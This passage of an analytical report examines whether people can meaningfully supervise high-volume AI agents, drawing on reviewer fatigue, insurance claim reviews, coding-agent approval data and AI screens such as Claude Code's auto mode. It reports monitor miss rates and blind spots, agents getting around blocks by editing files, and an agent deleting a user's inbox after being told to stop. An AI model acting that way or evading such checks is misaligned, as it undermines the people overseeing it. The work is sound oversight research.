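A reviewer's catch rate depends partly on how much she has to review, and companies adopt agents to get more done. If a proper check takes three minutes, the office employee has time to check 160 of her 1,200 daily proposals, and checking them all would take seven and a half people.

### What one reviewer can stop

Suppose an agent makes *n* proposals a day, a share *e* of them are wrong, and the reviewer stops a share *c* of the wrong ones. The number of wrong actions that go ahead each day is then

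*n* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

In the office case, *n* is 1,200 and *e* is 1%, so 12 proposals a day are wrong. The values of *c* below are unmeasured assumptions that illustrate the arithmetic. If she stops 90% of the wrong actions, 1.2 a day get through. If she stops 40%, 7.2 get through, and if she stops 10%, 10.8 do. Over a year of 250 working days, that is 300, 1,800 or 2,700 wrong actions.

She could instead make 160 proper checks and approve the other 1,040 proposals unread. If she picks the 160 at random, they will contain 1.6 of the 12 wrong actions on average. Even if a proper check stops 90% of those, she stops only 12% of the day's wrong actions. Glancing at each proposal for 24 seconds prevents more harm if a glance stops more than 12% of the wrong actions. Careful review of a random sample therefore prevents few mistakes, but it is a good way to estimate how many the agent makes.

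The next table shows what happens if the company gives her more work, assuming that her catch rate is 40% at 24 seconds per proposal and halves whenever her time per proposal halves.

| Proposals a day | Seconds for each | Wrong | Assumed catch rate | Stopped | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 48 | 6 | 80% | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,200 | 24 | 12 | 40% | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 2,400 | 12 | 24 | 20% | 4.8 | 19.2 |
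| 4,800 | 6 | 48 | 10% | 4.8 | 43.2 |

On this assumption she stops the same 4.8 mistakes a day at every volume, so every extra mistake gets through. Doubling the agent's output from 1,200 to 2,400 multiplies the mistakes that get through by about 2.7. The real curve is surely less regular. In six seconds she might still notice a payment of a million dollars for stationery, but hardly anything else. The mistakes that get through still grow faster than the volume if she catches a smaller share when she has less time, which is a weak assumption.

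### Why attention fails even when there is time

The quality of a person's work varies, and the arithmetic doesn't account for that. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why wartime radar operators missed signals. He had volunteers watch for two hours as a pointer moved round a dial in equal steps, and report every double step. They reported noticeably fewer after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. The office employee has more to do than Mackworth's volunteers had, but she does her task for eight hours.

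The rarity of errors would also reduce her catch rate, even in her first ten minutes, when she is fresh. People are more likely to miss something if it rarely appears, as the baggage experiment by Wolfe and colleagues showed. Searchers who seldom find anything stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find. Breaks and staff rotation, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, should help with vigilance but do much less to offset the effect of rarity.

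Despite the rarity effect, fewer mistakes can get through when the agent is better. At the miss rates in the baggage experiment, a reviewer of 1,000 items would miss 35 if 500 were bad and three if 10 were bad. She misses a larger share in the second case, and her catches fall from 465 to seven. That would be acceptable for hotel bookings. It is more worrying if one of the three she misses could cause a catastrophe, because the law may be relying on her to catch it.

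### Insurance claims, targets and drug alerts

Some of the clearest records of high-volume approval come from health insurance. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, built a system called PXDX, in which software checks the patient's diagnosis against a list of those that Cigna thinks justify the test or procedure. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a company doctor for rejection.

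In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, using Cigna's internal records, that its doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. That is about 3,000 each working day, two and a half times the office employee's queue. Former Cigna doctors said they signed off the claims in batches, and one said 50 took ten seconds.

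Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. When the reporters asked whether PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them, the company said the description was "incorrect" and repeatedly declined to elaborate.

Former employees said that the doctors did not see the patients' records, so if the reporting is right, alert doctors could not have done better than tired ones. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created PXDX, told the reporters that having doctors review each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and that Cigna would have had to hire many more of them. Before PXDX, Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. Most of the harm from high volume probably happens this way. The rules require a human decision, the number of cases makes a real decision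 expensive, and the company has someone sign without reviewing the case.

Cigna also timed the cases that its doctors did read. On dashboards from early 2022, Cigna's doctors had four minutes to decide whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, according to later ProPublica reporting republished by PNHP, an American doctors' campaign group. Medical directors complained to a colleague that this was too little time to do a good job. If they were right, the three minutes assumed for a proper check in the office case would be too short for decisions that difficult.

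In 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action over PXDX to go ahead. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he allowed claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition because Cigna itself requires a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. Such claims could let a court answer the formalist's question of whether a doctor who signs 50 rejections at once has evaluated any of them.

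The evidence about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, is much weaker because it comes from interviews. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used Lavender early in the war in Gaza to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day, and that officers mostly checked that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

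The figure of 20 seconds per approval is one officer's estimate from memory. If it is accurate, 50 approvals take less than 17 minutes, so the length of his working day did not limit him. Someone must have wanted quick approvals for another reason, and a legal limit on the number of approvals per day would not have changed that.

Hospitals have studied the problem for longer. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and a doctor can usually dismiss the warning with a click. Here the machine checks the person, unlike in the office employee's case, but the habit of clicking to make a box disappear may be similar. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reported that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that clinicians became less likely to accept alerts as they received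 more of them, particularly repeated ones.

Many of those alerts deserved to be dismissed. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined overrides by doctors in outpatient clinics and judged about half appropriate. The override rate alone therefore exaggerates how careless doctors are, but the other half were still a problem.

### Programmers who approve their agents' work

Claude Code users accept 93% of the agent's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes "approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they're approving". A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (instructions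 to the operating system). This fits the earlier finding that experienced users turn on auto-approve more often.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before it starts a piece of work, perhaps because people pay more attention to a single large decision than to the hundredth small one. But a user may also reject a safe plan because she wants the work done differently.

To see whether users notice danger, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. At some point in each session, the study replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

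Declining vigilance and the rarity of dangerous commands could each explain that drop, and the study can't separate their effects. A tester who has seen 50 harmless requests is more tired than a newcomer and has also learned that there is usually nothing to find. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the study compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than in their own code. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to want the human figure to be low. Independent researchers should repeat the study before legislators rely on the 13.6% figure, although only a large error would make the true figure reassuring.

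The best evidence from ordinary work comes from an anonymous software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

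Output per developer had nearly doubled by the tenth month. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company relied more on automated reviewers, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, because both their share and the total number of pull requests roughly tripled.

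Human review also became thinner. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about half of the total. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after, but roughly doubled the number she approved without comment. This closely resembles the employee in the table, who stops 4.8 mistakes a day however many proposals she gets. A comment is only a rough sign of scrutiny, since a reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing to say.

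The company's target counted merged pull requests, so it measured the extra output but not the change in review. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, as well as for output. They studied only one company, where managers were enthusiastic, there were no spending limits on AI tools, and developers could choose how much to use them. Other firms may produce less extra code and so put less strain on their reviewers.

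### Thirty thousand agents at once

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Under the definition quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, this means the AI can do most of a task from a general instruction "while [a] human supervises". Anthropic added that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work it had measured.

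In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened, analysing more than a billion decisions that month and blocking about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A separate automated system flagged about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people received about 50 of the most serious.

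Nobody could approve a billion decisions individually. At the office employee's 24 seconds each, it would take about 40,000 people working full-time for the month, and at three minutes each about 300,000. Many of the decisions are presumably trivial, such as opening a file, but even a small fraction would be too many to approve one by one. So when Anthropic says that a human supervises, it must mean something closer to a human over the loop, not that a human approves each action.

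That may be good supervision. Human involvement goes beyond the 50 transcripts a week, because employees instruct the agents and presumably read much of what they produce. But the oversight measures Engadget lists are how much agent activity the company monitors, how long review takes and how often agents' behaviour is flagged. An outsider could not learn from them how many harmful actions the monitor missed, or how much time the supervising employee spent on each task. If one of these agents took part in a billion-dollar theft, a court applying SB 53 would need to know both.

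### Does a high approval rate only show that the system is good?

A company could reply that its reviewer approves nearly everything because nearly everything deserves approval. This reply is correct but incomplete. Anthropic says that most of the requests Claude Code makes are probably for safe, routine commands.

When errors are rare, a careless reviewer's approval rate is almost the same as a perfect reviewer's. With an error rate of *e* and a catch rate of *c*, a reviewer who never refuses a correct proposal approves a share of 1 − *e* × *c*. If 1% of proposals are wrong, that is 99% for a perfect reviewer and 100% for one who reads nothing. In the table above, the employee's approval rate rises from 99.2% to 99.9% as her catch rate falls from 80% to 10%. Claude Code's 97% could mean that 3% of the requests were bad and users stopped them all, or that 20% were bad and users stopped 15%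 of those. Nobody can tell a good system from a bad reviewer by the approval rate unless they know *e* from another source.

Anthropic planted a command it knew to be dangerous among the requests each tester reviewed, and 86.4% of testers approved it. Almost all the other requests were safe, so their trust may have been reasonable on average, but that does not excuse approving the dangerous one. A reviewer who relies on the average adds no protection when the agent does something unusual.

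Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each rejection. Nobody can read a patient's file that quickly, so the average shows that the doctors were not reviewing files, even if every rejection was right. A longer time doesn't prove that a review took place, because a reviewer who takes three minutes may have spent them on something else.

Complaints are a poorer guide. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PXDX rejection. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor who did appeal, was refused twice and had to go to an outside reviewer before the company paid $350 for his blood test, seven months after he had it. Most patients with an equally good case would probably have paid the bill without appealing, which would have looked like agreement.

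The study by He and colleagues provides the strongest support for the company's reply. As human review decreased, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Some of the lost review may have had little effect. He and colleagues treat these findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but don't claim that quality held up, since their measures miss security incidents, undiscovered defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. Over a longer period, quality could hold up or decline.

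If a company proved its agent reliable enough to need no checking, that would be a good reason for the law to let the agent act alone. But it would not show that the employee who clicks "approve" is supervising the agent, and a law that exempts supervised systems would be crediting the company with supervision she isn't providing.

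## How often approval is needed and where checkpoints belong

A company that cannot have every action properly reviewed has to choose where to place checkpoints, the points at which the agent must pause for a human decision. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats this as a question of how to allocate a reviewer's limited attention. A reviewer who can read five requests carefully is likely to approve a dangerous one if it arrives among hundreds.

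### Five things a person can approve

Approval systems differ most in what they ask the person to approve.

| What she approves | What she can see | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | One step, often without the steps around it | Mistakes she is too tired to notice, and harm that appears only across many steps |
| A plan | The intended steps, before any of them happens | Departures from the plan, and problems that come to light later |
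| A class of actions ("always allow") | A description of future actions, but not the actions | Any harmful action that fits the description |
| Actions above a risk threshold | The actions that the company's rule selects | Mistakes that the rule treats as low-risk |
| Finished work | The result, and perhaps a log | Anything that took effect before she looked |

A supervisor who approves each action may still learn very little from the request on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a command without being able to tell what it would do. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, including some of the same ones, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.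 These are all reports of failures, so they don't show how often either habit leads to harm.

A plan shows the purpose and order of the steps, which a request to approve a single action does not. This may be one reason Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual actions. But a plan to "pay this month's invoices" doesn't list the suppliers, and the agent may not follow it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin therefore has two checkpoints, one for the plan and one for the finished pull request. At the second, the reviewer can catch departures from the plan.

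Many agents ask for confirmation only at the end. If the user then finds an error, she has to locate the step that caused it, correct it and have the agent redo everything that followed. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested whether checks along the way would save time. They built a model that places checks to minimise the total time, and had 48 people supervise agents both with these checks and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the time per task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. Participants in a smaller preliminary study didn't want to confirm every step, and one said that if they had to, "I'd rather do it myself".

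A simplified version of the trade-off shows how far apart the checks should be. Suppose each step takes *t* seconds and goes wrong with probability *e*, and each check takes *k* seconds and finds any error. If the user checks every *n* steps and errors are rare, an error wastes about half the steps since the last check. The cost per step is then roughly

*k*/*n* + *e* × *n* × *t*/2,

which is lowest when *n* = √(2*k*/(*e* × *t*)). With 20-second steps, one-minute checks and a 1% error rate, the best gap is about 24 steps. If the error rate is four times as high, the gap falls to about 12.

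This calculation and the experiment both measure time and assume that the agent can redo the work. That suits a spreadsheet, but it doesn't help decide when to check a payment that might go to the wrong supplier.

### Permission to "always allow"

A standing permission, such as a rule that the agent may always send calendar invitations, removes the most prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people who set such rules in advance are better protected. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an AI model to review them, and the third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or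 publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The people who set rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the overreaching actions. That was 20 percentage points less than the people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer.

Automatic approval explains little of this result. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133, and only 15 had run under an "allow" rule. The experiment is weak evidence against standing permissions, because participants granted so few. It is better evidence that writing rules in advance doesn't make people careful when the requests arrive. Participants may have felt that their rules had already screened out bad requests, but the three designs differed in too many ways for the study to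 show this.

The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. Eighteen prompts are also too few to tire anyone, so the experiment probably makes approving every action look better than it would be in an office with 1,200 prompts.

Companies can limit the damage from a standing permission by making it narrow or temporary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes accounts from companies that do this. In Tencent's coding agent, permission to edit files ends with the session, while permission to run a particular command can be permanent for a project. If a later command looks suspicious, the user has to approve it even if it matches a pattern she has already allowed. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong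 Kong, authorises its payroll agent for one monthly cycle at a time. The human resources director specifies which records the agent may read and the most it may transfer, and the company's hardware blocks anything else.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and they include no data on how well the controls work. But an expiry date addresses a weakness of standing permissions, which stay in force even when circumstances change. A manager who let an agent pay a supplier in January may not know in June that somebody has changed the supplier's bank details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) argues that an agent with lasting authority needs conditions for renewing and revoking it, a budget limit, checkpoints and records.

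The checkpoint also has to be outside the agent's control. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. IMDA advises companies to build approvals into the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction.

### When a checkpoint pays

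A checkpoint is worth its cost if

*e* × *c* × *L* > *k*,

where *e* is the chance that the action is wrong, *c* the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops, *L* the loss from a wrong action and *k* the cost of the review. Suppose that 1% of payments are wrong, the reviewer stops 60% of those, and each wrong payment loses $5,000. A review then saves 1% × 60% × $5,000 = $30 on average. If it takes eight minutes of an employee who costs $30 an hour, it costs $4, so it is well worth doing. At the same error and catch rates, the review breaks even when the loss is about $667.

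The 60% is an assumption. It is close to what Yan's participants achieved when they approved each action, but they had seven bad actions to find among 18, which is much easier than finding one in 100.

The rule also helps decide whether review should come before or after the action. If a reviewer would catch the same mistakes either way, checking first is better only because some of the loss may be impossible to recover later. The extra value of checking first is therefore *e* × *c* × *D*, where *D* is the unrecoverable part of the loss. *D* is close to zero for a hotel booking with free cancellation, but nearly the whole loss for an email that discloses a customer's medical records.

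### Losses that nobody can undo or price

For the worst outcomes, nobody knows the numbers that the rule requires. If an action has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a billion-dollar loss, a reviewer who stops 60% of such errors saves $60 per review on average. If the chance is one in a billion, she saves 60 cents. A $4 review is worthwhile in the first case but not the second, and no practical test of an agent could distinguish the two probabilities. For actions that could do irreversible harm on that scale, a fixed requirement to stop and ask is safer than a calculation.

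A company may also ignore losses that fall on other people. When the office agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may lose a year's salary, while the company hires somebody else. If the company counts only its own losses, checking rejections never looks worth the cost. This is one reason for the law to require review of decisions about people even when the review costs the company more than it saves.

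### Harmless steps that add up

Another weakness of the rule is that it is applied to each action separately. Suppose the company requires approval for payments above the break-even figure of $667, and the agent pays a fraudulent supplier $450 on 40 occasions. Reviewing a $450 payment would cost $4 and save $2.70 on average, so under the rule none of the 40 payments is reviewed, and the company loses $18,000.

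Zhu and Cai describe this as a problem of composition, in which a sequence of permitted actions has a result that nobody would have permitted. Requiring approval for every action doesn't solve it, because the reviewer might also find each $450 payment reasonable. A checkpoint based on the running total would do better. If the agent had to stop before its payments to a new supplier exceeded $2,000 in a month, it would pause at the fifth payment, after $1,800 had been lost. The research group's agent that kept declining meetings with students would have needed a limit on refusals instead.

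Some errors spread because later steps rely on an earlier one. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure and then orders too much or too little stock. A reviewer who compares each order with that figure would find that they agree. Checking the figure itself would do more to catch the error than checking every order against it.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint can also come too late. A programmer who reviews an agent's pull request before merging it can keep bad code out of the product, but the agent may already have done harm by exposing a password or contacting an outside service while testing the code. They would place the checkpoint just before a change that is hard to reverse, and show the person exactly what will change. Before buying a plane ticket, for instance, the agent should show the itinerary, the travellers,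 the final price and any restrictions, because "shall I proceed?" gives the user nothing to check.

### 160 careful reviews or 1,200 quick clicks

The office employee can review 160 proposals a day at three minutes each, or click through all 1,200. A random sample of 160 would miss most of the mistakes, but the company could instead send her the 160 proposals where a mistake would do the most harm.

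Suppose 1% of each group is wrong, and a mistake costs $5,000 among those 160 and $50 among the other 1,040. Without review, the company would lose an average of $8,520 a day: $8,000 from the risky group and $520 from the rest. The table uses an assumed catch rate of 60% for careful reviews and two possible rates for quick clicks.

| How she spends the day | Mistakes stopped | Loss prevented | Loss that remains |
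|---|---|---|---|
| 160 careful reviews of the riskiest actions (60%) | 0.96 | $4,800 | $3,720 |
| 1,200 quick clicks (40%) | 4.8 | $3,408 | $5,112 |
| 1,200 quick clicks (10%) | 1.2 | $852 | $7,668 |

The careful reviews prevent the most loss, even though they stop the fewest mistakes. Quick approvals would prevent more loss only if the reviewer caught more than about 56% of mistakes while spending 24 seconds on each approval.

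The result depends heavily on the company's ability to identify the risky proposals. If the 160 it picked were no riskier than average, her careful reviews would prevent only about $680 of losses, less than quick clicks would at the lower catch rate. A computer can easily tell a large payment from a small one, but it is much harder to tell which of 300 emails contains something the company shouldn't disclose.

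The other 1,040 actions would go ahead without anyone's approval. Her company would need to hold or reverse any that went wrong, so the condition that she must have time to notice and act would apply here too.

### What the guidance recommends

IMDA's framework says that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. It recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints" and gives four kinds of trigger:

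- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approving any purchase above a certain amount.

The trigger for unusual behaviour can catch problems that any value threshold would miss. The trigger for irreversible actions, taken literally, would require the office employee to approve every email. If the agent sends 300 emails a day, those alone are nearly twice as many as she can review properly. The company would have to combine the triggers, perhaps by asking her only about emails that go to new recipients or contain personal data.

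IMDA also wants the form of approval to fit the decision. A reviewer can simply approve or refuse access to a database, but letting her edit a plan before the agent starts may be more productive. For high-risk actions, the company could require her to write down her reasons. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, although a low rejection rate may just mean the agent performs well. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it by default.

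In one of IMDA's case studies, the business-software company Dayos sorted requests to its IT department by risk, scoring each type on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits some of them. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

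Dayos therefore has people carry out the most dangerous actions themselves instead of relying on approval. Its lowest tier is more questionable because it includes password resets, which the company classes as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing it back won't recover anything the impostor has copied.

An international scientific meeting that Singapore hosted in May 2026 led to a similar principle, that people should make structured decisions at defined points, depending on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The methods include approval before an action, live monitoring, review in batches and help from AI. Companies may relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

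If an employee approved 99.9% of an agent's proposals without reading them, that record is weak evidence that the company should give the agent more autonomy. Planted errors or a separate audit would provide better evidence.

Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to tell whether they follow such advice. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that only six made clear where checkpoints came in relation to consequential actions. Only two clearly described how to undo or repair an action's effects. One researcher did the main coding, the sample wasn't representative, and the systems may have controls that the documents don't mention. But a regulator with only the public documents usually couldn't tell whether a person approves a payment before or after it leaves the account.

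### Does one approval supervise the thousand actions that follow?

None of the laws discussed so far says that it does. Most don't address the question, and where a law or court comes close to addressing it, the answer is usually no.

The nearest American precedent is the Second Circuit's ruling that releasing a whole campaign of text messages with one click was like turning on a switch. The ruling concerned an old statute on telephone diallers, so it doesn't bind a court interpreting a law on AI, but its reasoning would apply to an employee who approves a plan and leaves for the day.

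British data-protection guidance is clearer about decisions about people. The ICO's draft requires meaningful human involvement in each one, so if a manager gives the office agent standing permission to reject applicants who score below 60, every rejection is still solely automated.

Nannini and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act has no legal category of "agent", and that its definition of an AI system covers "varying levels of autonomy". This includes both agents that need confirmation for every action and agents that need none. The Act therefore still covers a system whose plan has been approved, but Article 14 leaves open whether that approval would be adequate oversight for a high-risk system.

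California's SB 53 gives a company the most room to argue that one approval is enough. Its clause refers only to "conduct", and approving a plan arguably counts as overseeing the conduct that follows. The EU's definition of high-frequency trading, by contrast, refers to human intervention for "individual trades or orders", which shows that lawmakers can require involvement in each action. A court applying SB 53 would still have to decide whether the oversight was meaningful, and the statute doesn't specify how closely the approval must match what the agent later did.

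People who count a single approval as supervision tend to confuse authorising an action with supervising it. Someone who signs a blank cheque has authorised the payment and may have to honour it, but she hasn't checked the amount. The approval may also authorise less than it seems to. Shi and DiFranzo cite work on delegation that treats an agent's authority as limited and revocable. On that view, a user's general request doesn't permit everything the agent does to fulfil it.

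A sensible legal test would depend on what the person could have refused when she gave approval. Suppose an agent shows an employee a list of 40 invoices with their suppliers, amounts and delivery notes. If she reads the list and approves it with one click, she has supervised all 40 payments, provided the system lets the agent pay only what is on the list. If she approves a plan to "handle the invoices", she has supervised the decision to use the agent for that job, but none of the payments.

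## Whether another AI system may do part of the supervising

A company that cannot have a person review every action an AI agent takes can use a second AI model, or screen, to check actions before they happen. The screen lets most of them through and sends the few that remain to a person. Makers of coding agents already offer this arrangement, and Anthropic has published error rates for its version.

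### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code users who tired of approving each action could confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, or turn off the prompts and accept the risk. In March 2026 Anthropic described a third option, auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions "instead of you" (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). The company began making auto mode the default in August. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, although the configuration for American health-privacy rules still starts with manual approval.

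Anthropic's engineers describe a process with four steps:

1. Some actions skip the screen. Reading and searching files change nothing, so they go ahead. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions.
2. The screen gives a quick yes or no on everything else, including commands and web requests, and leans towards blocking.
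3. If the quick answer is to block, the screen reasons through the action at more length and may let it through after all.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. If nobody is at the keyboard, the program ends the run.

The screen receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that a persuasive excuse could not sway the decision, and left out the files and web pages because they may contain hostile instructions.

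OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way to proceed in four of those cases and asked the user in three. At that rate, the screen would contact the office employee about once every three days.

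### How often the screen is wrong

Anthropic has measured auto mode in several ways. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it independently on deliberately ambiguous requests, such as ones that left unclear which files the agent could delete.

| Test | Dangerous actions let through | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff | Not measured | 0.4% |
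| Anthropic: 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Anthropic: 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% | Not measured |
| Independent: 253 actions on ambiguous requests | 81% | 32% of those the screen evaluated |

The 17% is the most relevant of Anthropic's own figures because it comes from cases that really happened. But it represents only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

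The 81% is so much higher partly because 37% of the actions in that test were edits to project files, which the screen never checks. An agent that could not delete something with a command often got the same result by editing a file. But the screen also missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did evaluate. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to the workload and do not think the two results conflict. Their test dates from April, and Anthropic has since given the screen more information about the project it is protecting. The error rate probably depends heavily on how clearly the user said what the agent was allowed to do.

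In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode's screen is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, but in August it argued for auto mode by comparing the screen with what users actually do. The screen blocked 89% of the planted commands, while paid testers refused 13.6%. Both claims can be true, since few people review carefully all day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

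The rest of the August evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the sessions, and users may choose manual approval for riskier work. In another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no screen, so the screen could have stopped very few attacks.

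### What the screen adds

Fatigue does not affect an AI screen. Testers who met the planted command late in a session refused it less often, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. A screen also keeps up however many actions the agent takes, and a company can fix it for every user at once, faster than any employer could retrain all its reviewers. When the AI safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic adjusted the screen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed in a set Anthropic had never seen. It missed about 2% of the attacks the old version had caught.

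If the screen removes most of the harmless proposals, the person also has more time to review each of the others, and wrong ones are less rare among them. The baggage experiment suggests that both changes would help her.

### Blind spots

A screen helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. The screen that Anthropic described in March was itself a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) used Claude models to grade reviews by Claude models and warns that such evaluators can favour outputs like their own.

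In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screen recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change to a program, and the agent might overwrite the project's history to do it because it read the request too broadly. The screen then makes the same mistake. The user would know that she hadn't meant that, but the office employee might not, because the requests that the agent acts on mostly come from her colleagues.

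Some dangers will be missed by both the AI screener and the human supervisor. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. In one project it does only that, but in another, someone has written the build instructions so that the same command deletes the source code. A person or AI system that judges only the command has to give the same answer in both projects.

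Wu and colleagues built a screen that runs each command in a sealed copy of the project, checks the changes for harm, and undoes the command if it was harmful. On tasks with harm hidden in this way, 7.8% ended badly, compared with between 35% and 94% under six existing systems, including auto mode. The screen blocked only 1% of the matching harmless tasks. The method works less well for office work because nobody can undo a sent email, so their version disables the network.

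Results from Anthropic's planted commands suggest that people also tend to miss the commands an AI screen misses. The screen missed 116 of the 1,053, and the testers had refused only six of those. If the two sets of mistakes were unrelated, the testers should have refused about 16. Together, the screen and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the screen alone. Six is a small number, and these testers were clicking through every prompt, so a fresher reviewer might do better.

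### Sixty proposals instead of 1,200

Suppose that the screen passes on 5% of the office agent's 1,200 daily actions and lets the other 1,140 go ahead. The employee now has 60 proposals to judge and eight minutes for each. If the screen passes on a share *s* of the 12 wrong actions, and she stops a share *c* of the wrong ones she sees, the two of them stop

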